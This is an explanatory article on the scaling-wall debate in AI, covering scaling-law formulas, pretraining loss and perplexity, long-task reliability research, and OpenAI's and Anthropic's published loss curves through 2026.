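# Is AI progress hitting a scaling wall? Where capability gains now come from

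## What is the scaling-wall argument?

The scaling-wall argument is the claim that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will level off because training ever larger models on ever more data brings ever smaller gains. The "wall" is the point where this approach stops working. The argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which developers improved for several years mostly by making them bigger. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, fitted formulas that estimate how well a model will predict text, given its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Many people in the field concluded that scaling would greatly advance AI, perhaps as far as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual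 work a person can.

Much money and planning depends on whether scaling continues to work. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) estimated that investors had staked about half a trillion dollars on scaling. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic in *Will scaling work*. He reasoned that AI could automate most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner if scaling continues to work, but that AGI looks much further away if it does not.

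### How a model is made and used

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The program repeats this across the whole body of text. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and sees roughly 200 million between birth and adulthood. The result of pretraining is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or three more questions of the same sort, since both patterns occur in its training text.

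Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers give the base model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. The grader can be a person, another model, or a short program that checks whether code runs. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, says instead that pretraining creates the abilities, and RL and similar techniques draw them out. Much of the argument about a wall depends on which description is more accurate.

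Inference is the use of the finished model, whose numbers no longer change. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and every token takes computation, so a model that first writes out a long chain of reasoning uses more than one that answers at once. People in the field call this extra computation test-time compute.

### Compute, loss and perplexity

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with both model size and the amount of data, so training a model twice as large on twice as much text takes about four times the compute. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, compared 10²⁷ FLOP to running a standard laptop for 30 million years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that compute, according to Radar Digital's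 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model in predicting text it has not seen. Researchers note the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results. With natural logarithms, a token that the model was certain of adds 0 to the sum, a token at 50 per cent adds 0.69, and a token at 1 per cent adds 4.6. Lower is better. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity, and a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning gives the conversion to perplexity proper:

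perplexity = e^(loss)

Perplexity is easier to interpret because it works as what the lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* call "a kind of branching factor". A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned 100% probability to every correct token. A model that rolled a fair 1,000-sided die for each token would have a perplexity of 1,000.

In November 2026 Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models, which the company had tested on its own internal code. GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, scored about 0.91. He did not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, the perplexity is e^0.91, or about 2.5, which means GPT-4's base model typically gave the correct token a probability of around 40 per cent. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Because the difference compounds with each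 token, a gap of 0.08 per token makes the true text of a 100-token passage about 3,000 times more probable under GPT-4 than under GPT-3.5.

Loss figures from different laboratories are seldom comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that each laboratory tests on its own text and tokenizes it in its own way, and both choices change the score. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, he cautioned that readers could compare its shape with OpenAI's but not its height (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its own base model on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenization method. A larger problem is that loss doesn't measure what RL or longer reasoning adds, although Pachocki himself calls the increase in capabilities from reasoning drastic.

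### Five claims under one name

The term "scaling wall" can refer to at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. In his 2025 article, Marcus cited evidence that bears on three different questions. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that current models were hitting the same ceiling on capabilities, which concerns what models can do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had remarked that scaling laws are not physical laws, which concerns whether they will continue to hold. Marcus also cited the persistent errors of Grok 3, which Elon Musk said had 15 times the compute of its predecessor. Those errors bear on whether scale can ever produce a reliable system.

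1. Pretraining loss stops falling. To test this, a developer trains a larger model and measures its loss on the same unseen text as before. If the largest runs at several laboratories came out well above the loss that the scaling laws predict for them, that would count for the claim; runs that landed on the predicted curve would count against it. What matters is loss against compute, and a chart of loss against release date can mislead, because a developer may stop building larger models for a while. GPT-5 came out in 2025 with less pretraining compute than the model before it, by an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that Transformer reported. A flat line between those two models would reveal little about what a bigger one could do. There is also a floor somewhere, since no model can predict real text perfectly, and nobody knows where it lies. Pachocki expects the number to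 fall more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small improvement then corresponding to a larger jump in ability.

2. Loss falls, but capability stops rising. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a better guess at a programmer's choice of variable name lowers it just as a better grasp of the program does. Nothing guarantees that the next improvement will be of the useful kind. Suppose developers took two base models, one with clearly lower loss, and gave both the same post-training. If the better predictor did no better on hard new tasks, the claim would gain support, and it would lose support if that model scored higher or did things its predecessor could not do at all. Old tests are of little use for this: GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a score near 100 per cent has no room to rise. Comparing finished products is not enough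 either, because their scores mix the effect of lower loss with the effect of post-training.

3. Each further gain costs too much to be worth buying. Here the scaling laws may hold exactly and ability may follow, and the trouble is the price. GPT models before GPT-5 grew by roughly a factor of 100 from one generation to the next, according to Transformer, and few budgets can keep up with that for long. Loss curves and test scores cannot settle a question of economics. Developers who had the chips and the money but declined to train larger models would be evidence for the claim, as would large models that never earned back their cost. Evidence against it would be developers ordering bigger runs and customers paying enough to cover them. One complication is that a developer may skip a bigger pretraining run because a cheaper way to the same ability has turned up. Pretraining is then a poor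 buy for the moment, while progress as a whole may have become cheaper.

4. Data, chips, power or money run out. In this case developers would pay for the next step but cannot get what it needs. The Skeptic in Patel's debate, which was online by February 2024, warns that high-quality language data will run out within a year. As for chips, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run models, at the start of 2025. A single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Postponed training runs would support the claim if the cause was a shortage, and so would a slowdown in the growth of training compute. Supply that kept pace would count against it, and so would good substitutes, such as model-generated text that trained new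 models as well as human writing does. A shortage of chips or electricity can end once someone has built the factory or the power station, whereas nobody can order another internet's worth of human writing.

5. Scaling continues to help but cannot reach human-level intelligence. Someone who believes this can accept every rising curve in the field, since the claim predicts no slowdown at any particular date. The evidence in its favour would be failures of the same kind in each larger model, such as confident invention of facts, above all if a system built on different principles avoided them. Only a system from the present line of development that did the full range of what people can do would refute it outright; success in one field after another weakens it by degrees. Two definitions also have to be fixed beforehand. "Scaling" may mean pretraining alone or may take in RL and test-time compute,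 and researchers do not agree on what human-level intelligence is.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A chip shortage could halt larger training runs while the scaling laws still held, and progress would continue despite a flat loss curve if RL kept adding new abilities.

### Marcus and his opponents

Marcus used the image of a wall well before it became a slogan. He wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which all these models depend, "may well be approaching a wall". *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), which he published in the magazine Nautilus that March, was the first well-known statement of the argument. GPT-3 was then perhaps the best-known AI system, and ChatGPT came out eight months later.

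He made two objections to the scaling laws. First, they tracked how well models predicted words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. Second, they were observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, a trend in chip production that lasted for decades before it arguably began to slow. He thought scaling might already be faltering, because researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and elsewhere had found that models larger than GPT-3 improved less reliably on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His own example was a prompt in which a very thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

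Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software. As evidence, he cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries 3 to 1. So he raised doubts in the essay about future loss, the link from loss to capability, and whether scale could ever be enough. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, which is the fifth claim.

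The heads of the large laboratories have mostly held that scaling continues to improve models. Two months after the essay, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, said, "It's all about scale now!" When doubts spread in late 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered, "There is no wall". *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* also reports a more guarded reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who saw no evidence that progress was levelling off but said that it "could stop at any time".

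Another reply accepts part of the argument. In *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, acknowledged reports that pretraining had plateaued, including one from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but responded that pretraining is only one part of AI development. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that improvement was shifting towards post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. By February 2025, Marcus had conceded that test-time compute would help for a time on some problems. But he observed that its developers all demonstrated it on mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of data with verified answers, and he doubted that it would work as well in open-ended real-world situations.

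## Do the scaling laws themselves predict a plateau?

Even if the scaling laws hold exactly, which Marcus doubted, they predict diminishing returns. Each further cut in pretraining loss takes more compute than the last, and in later versions of the laws, the loss can never fall below a certain floor. But the laws only describe loss, so forecasting what a model can do also requires an estimate of how loss relates to ability. Most of the disagreement is about that relationship.

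### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and looked for curves that fitted the results. When developers divide the compute well and have enough data, they found, loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and tokenization. The exponent, 0.050, sets how fast loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Another 11 per cent fall takes another tenfold increase in compute. This relationship is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so it can look like steady progress.

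The formula cannot hold forever, because with enough compute it would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked, and nobody can predict real text perfectly. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

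Because the two penalties add together, a developer who enlarges only the model soon gains very little. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had recommended using most new compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Part of the difference arose because Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a large range of tasks, using the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and about five times the data. The formula is now called the Chinchilla scaling law.

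The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the published curve fit them poorly. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had caused much of the error. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They strengthen the practical advice because they imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the old constants implied about 70.

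With the original constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With the corrected ones it is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data take a hundred times the compute, and the predicted loss then drops to 1.81 or 1.89. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
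|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Under the corrected formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.09, the next by 0.04 and the one after that by less than 0.02. The lower rows are far outside the range of the experiments, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

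### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the scaling laws pessimistically in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Using Kaplan's exponent, he calculated that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.050), or 2^20). Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often treat a problem as intractable when its cost grows exponentially. A 20th power grows more slowly than that, but Ord noted that they rarely meet powers above 3 in practice and would rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grew as the 20th power. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each felt like a leap, he wrote, but each took around 70 times the compute of the one before, and one would hope to notice an improvement with 70 times the resources. He therefore sees the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable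 scaling". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already halved the error once with a million times the compute, and that if they wanted to halve it twice more, "probably it's game over".

The arithmetic is right, but how bad it looks depends on the measure. In Ord's example, loss falls from 6 to 3, which is equivalent to perplexity falling from about 400 to about 20. The same million-fold increase therefore doubles accuracy on Ord's definition and makes the model's guesses twenty times narrower, and neither number is the true measure of quality.

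Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it implies that enough compute could remove the whole loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.97, because 1.82 of it is irreducible. Developers can halve only the remaining 0.16. If they divide the compute in the best way, this reducible part falls as compute to the power −0.18, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute (about 90 times with the original constants). That is a large increase, but far less than a millionfold. The floor also explains why Chinchilla's loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, as any curve that approaches a floor above zero does. Ord counted this bend as a further mark against scaling.

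Ord's argument is strongest as one about cost. He accepts that what people care about may scale well even when a technical measure scales poorly. He writes that real-world impact and revenue could grow much faster than accuracy, and that if each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, developers can continue until chips, power or data run out.

### How much is a small fall in loss worth?

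Kaplan and colleagues raised the question of a plateau in the original paper. They wrote that their trends had to level off at some point because natural language is partly unpredictable. If developers followed their advice and increased data slowly, the formula for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. The two lines crossed at a loss of about 1.7 and at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Ord's figures, more than twenty times as much, and was plainly better than GPT-3. The conflict between the two formulas came from the advice to add so little data, which Hoffmann's team overturned two years later.

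The same passage also contains a counterargument. If a string of random tokens were added to every text in the test set, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount and real improvements would look smaller in percentage terms. It would make more sense to measure how far each model's loss is above the floor set by unpredictable text, and even a small decrease in that distance might be "a significant boost in qualitative performance". Ordinary text contains a lot of similar noise, such as people's names and arbitrary choices of wording. Pachocki makes a version of this argument when he says that smaller gains near the floor will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

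A hypothetical example shows how a large gain in ability could barely change the loss. Suppose that one token in every thousand of a mathematical text decides whether the argument is correct, and that an old model gives the right token a probability of 1 per cent while a better model gives it 90 per cent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1000, or about 0.0045, which would hardly show on a chart. But better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

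There is some evidence that small falls in loss can bring useful gains. OpenAI says it had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and that they began to produce groundbreaking results once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. But these models had also gone through post-training, so lower loss can't account for all of the improvement.

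No one knows how near the floor is, either. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's test covered about half of the remaining distance if the floor is at 0.6, but only about a fifth if it is at 0.2. Pachocki's prediction of larger leaps near the floor may well be right, but it is an extrapolation that the scaling laws do not imply.

One can also plot a test score, instead of loss, against spending. CSET, Georgetown University's technology think tank, did this for computer programs written by AI in a now rather old analysis. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 per cent. A billion dollars would buy about 80 per cent, and a trillion only 90. Users had already beaten those numbers by finding better ways to apply existing models. A score with a maximum of 100 also has to flatten as it nears the top.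 Going from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of failures, and failures are what matter in work with many steps.

### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has t steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole. The chance of success is then p^t. The longest task that the model completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the model completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9 per cent the figure is about 693, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,931. A test of single steps would record gains of 0.9 and then 0.09 percentage points, which looks like a plateau, while the length of a feasible task grew tenfold each time.

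*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. The length of software task that AI agents could complete was then doubling about every seven months, and the paper points out that this could happen even with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

Those gains could still take a lot of compute. At high accuracies, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length of the task means halving the error rate. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling would take about 50 times as much compute, and going from 69 steps to 693 would take about 400,000 times as much. Nobody has shown that errors and loss are linked in this way, and developers have other means of reducing errors. But anyone who uses the compounding argument to answer Ord still has to explain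 how developers would pay for the extra accuracy. The argument does show that a flattening accuracy score isn't evidence of a flattening in the length of task a model can complete.

It also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake, both of which Sinha and colleagues call simplifications. They tested the first assumption with an exercise that needs neither knowledge nor planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets a word and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent, that chance would not have fallen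 to 50 per cent until turn 69.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family and declined to fit a scaling law. Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to include different numbers of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters could handle a long, error-free record, but they were just as prone to make more errors when the record contained them, so size alone did not solve the problem.

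Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not get beyond six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. These models are now more than a year old, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on this exercise necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, models that were all nearly perfect on a single step differed widely in how many steps they could complete.

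For realistic tasks, the best data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents and measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model predicts that the task length an agent completes 80 per cent of the time is 0.32 of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. The predicted length is about a seventh of the half-life for 90 per cent reliability and about a seventieth for 99 per cent. Ord used 170 tasks, all of which a computer could mark,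 and left open whether the pattern extends to other kinds of work.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a result from Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra number, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means that failure becomes less likely the longer the agent has worked without failing. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, with no sign that larger models had a lower k.

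The change matters most where people need high reliability. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99 per cent reliable on tasks of about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if k were 0.6. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the task length it gives for 99 per cent reliability is about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that such lengths are deeply uncertain.

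Even the declining failure rate is now in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't establish it. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and the long tasks an agent completes are mostly the easy ones. The overall failure rate therefore appears to decline with length even if it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Repeated attempts at the same task show how much tasks differ, which helps to distinguish this effect from a real decline. Zhao found no evidence of a decline for any model in METR's repeated runs. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the failure rate seemed if anything to rise, though this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The result in the newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would require experiments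 that run the same task at several lengths.

None of these curves has a ceiling. In each, if the overall failure rate falls and the curve keeps its shape, the feasible task length grows in proportion, at both 50 and 99 per cent reliability. The curves differ in how much shorter a task must be to be completed dependably rather than half the time. That difference is large in practice, but it does not imply a plateau. The scaling laws predict diminishing returns in loss, and rising costs for anyone who relies on pretraining alone. They do not predict that useful ability will level off or guarantee that it will keep growing.

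## Did pretraining stop improving?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, and then fell steeply in 2026. Outsiders learned this only in November 2026, when OpenAI published the figures. Until then, people who thought that pretraining had hit a wall relied on news reports, a conference talk and the reception of two models, none of which included a measurement of loss.

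### The reports of late 2024

On 9 November 2024 the news site The Information reported on Orion, OpenAI's planned next major model after GPT-4. Altman had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after about a fifth of its training. But employees who had tried it said the overall improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some researchers doubted that it was reliably better at coding. Two days later Reuters reported that several laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to outperform GPT-4. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

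The three reports agreed, but most of their sources were anonymous, and some may have been sources for more than one report. The reports also described insiders' opinions of the models' abilities. Orion's testers could have been unimpressed even if its loss was exactly what OpenAI's scaling laws predicted.

In December Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because text was running short. He argued that chips and clusters keep growing, but there is only one internet, and developers had already used most of it. This forecast about the supply of text does not imply that loss had stopped falling in 2024.

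In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo observed that the laws on advanced AI then under way in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were mostly based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable systems. He wrote that growing evidence suggested this approach might be hitting a wall, and that companies were turning to reasoning at answer time instead. A rule that identifies risky models by their training compute, as the EU's AI Act does, would then miss some of them.

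### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. He found it a little better at everything, but in ways that were hard to point to. Altman introduced it as "a giant, expensive model" and said it would not get outstanding benchmark scores. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its developer API in July.

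GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected another leap like the one to GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so its performance didn't show what a larger pretraining run would achieve.

OpenAI may have chosen a smaller run because returns to pretraining were failing, which would have made a larger one a waste. There are at least three other explanations, and they are consistent with each other.

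When GPT-4.5 came out, Altman said OpenAI had run out of GPUs and could not offer the model to all paying customers at once, let alone spare GPUs for a larger training run.

Post-training had also become the cheaper way to improve a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Developers had spent little on this kind of training, so they could increase their spending many times over before it cost as much as pretraining. Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 was that OpenAI could get more out of extra post-training on a smaller model, and lacked the time and chips to post-train a model of GPT-4.5's size as heavily.

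The third problem was the cost of serving a very large model. The chips that run a model have to hold its parameters in memory and exchange data for every token they produce. A typical server at the time had eight chips with fast connections between them. A model too big for one server had to be spread over several with slower connections between them, which made each answer slow and expensive. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips, but few were in place in early 2025. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, so a model that is expensive to serve is also expensive to post-train. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training that had greatly improved o1, and people compared it with smaller models that had received that training.

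If these three explanations are right, developers should have gone back to pretraining once they had better hardware and had used up the easiest gains from reinforcement learning. If pretraining had instead hit a wall, going back would have achieved little. The figures from 2026 make it possible to check which happened.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published the base-model loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki rounded the values he gave in the text, but Kaplan's reply gave more exact ones for several models, as summarised in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Microsoft added its own model, MAI-2 Base. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

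| Base model | Release | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | late 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 2026 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model behind its mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

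Leaving out GPT-4.5, the loss fell by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. These models are not separate attempts to improve pretraining, so the small drop is weaker evidence of a wall than it appears. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which is what we would expect if OpenAI built the two reasoning models by reinforcement learning on the GPT-4o base or a close relative. The three differ greatly in ability, and that gap is evidence about reinforcement learning. A chart of released models also omits runs that failed or that OpenAI abandoned.

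GPT-4.5 is the one clear attempt at a much larger run, and its loss fell by 0.034, less than two scaling laws predict for ten times GPT-4's compute. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 predicts a loss of about 0.81. A formula with a floor predicts a smaller drop. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. The floor on this test must be below 0.76, because a later model reached that figure. GPT-4's loss was therefore at least 0.15 above the floor, and GPT-4.5 should have reduced it by at least 0.05.

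This shortfall is the best evidence in OpenAI's figures for failing returns, but it isn't strong. DeepMind fitted its constants to general text and much smaller models, and Karpathy's factor of ten is a round number. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which could explain the whole shortfall.

Pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's, and later models went below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the published points and estimates the date when they meet. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.117, which takes nine months at the second rate, would take more than five years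 at the first.

The ratio of seven is fragile because a handful of models released within a year determine the second line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio also compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, within a year or so. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026 falls by roughly 0.06 a year, so a company that had improved steadily since 2022 would have reached about the same loss.

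### A breakthrough or a backlog?

Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation by AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a version of this explanation that makes the fall less impressive, and criticises METR for omitting it. According to gw, it was widely known in the field that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date matches the bend in METR's chart. The model behind the mathematical results seems to have followed five or six months later, which left time for another training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research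 all at once, and then used the computers it had accumulated in the meantime.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that any more dramatic explanation has to beat it. That seems right. It also gives a different reading of 2023 to 2025 from both the sceptics' and the defenders'. OpenAI may not have given up on pretraining because the returns were poor or because post-training was a better buy. It may have tried and, for practical reasons, failed. Large runs can go wrong through hardware faults, software bugs or a bad mix of data, and to someone outside the company such a failure looks the same as a law of diminishing returns.

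The other laboratories' figures are useful because those laboratories may not have had OpenAI's difficulties. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, also sloped downwards. According to Techkoll, METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

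So the pause was not industry-wide. If pretraining had stopped yielding gains in general, Anthropic should have stalled too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its next two versions do have nearly equal losses, but these may be further cases of one base model under several names. The steadier decline in Anthropic's loss also supports gw's idea of a backlog, because a company that falls behind has more to catch up on. But a backlog doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's own decline in loss seems to have sped up.

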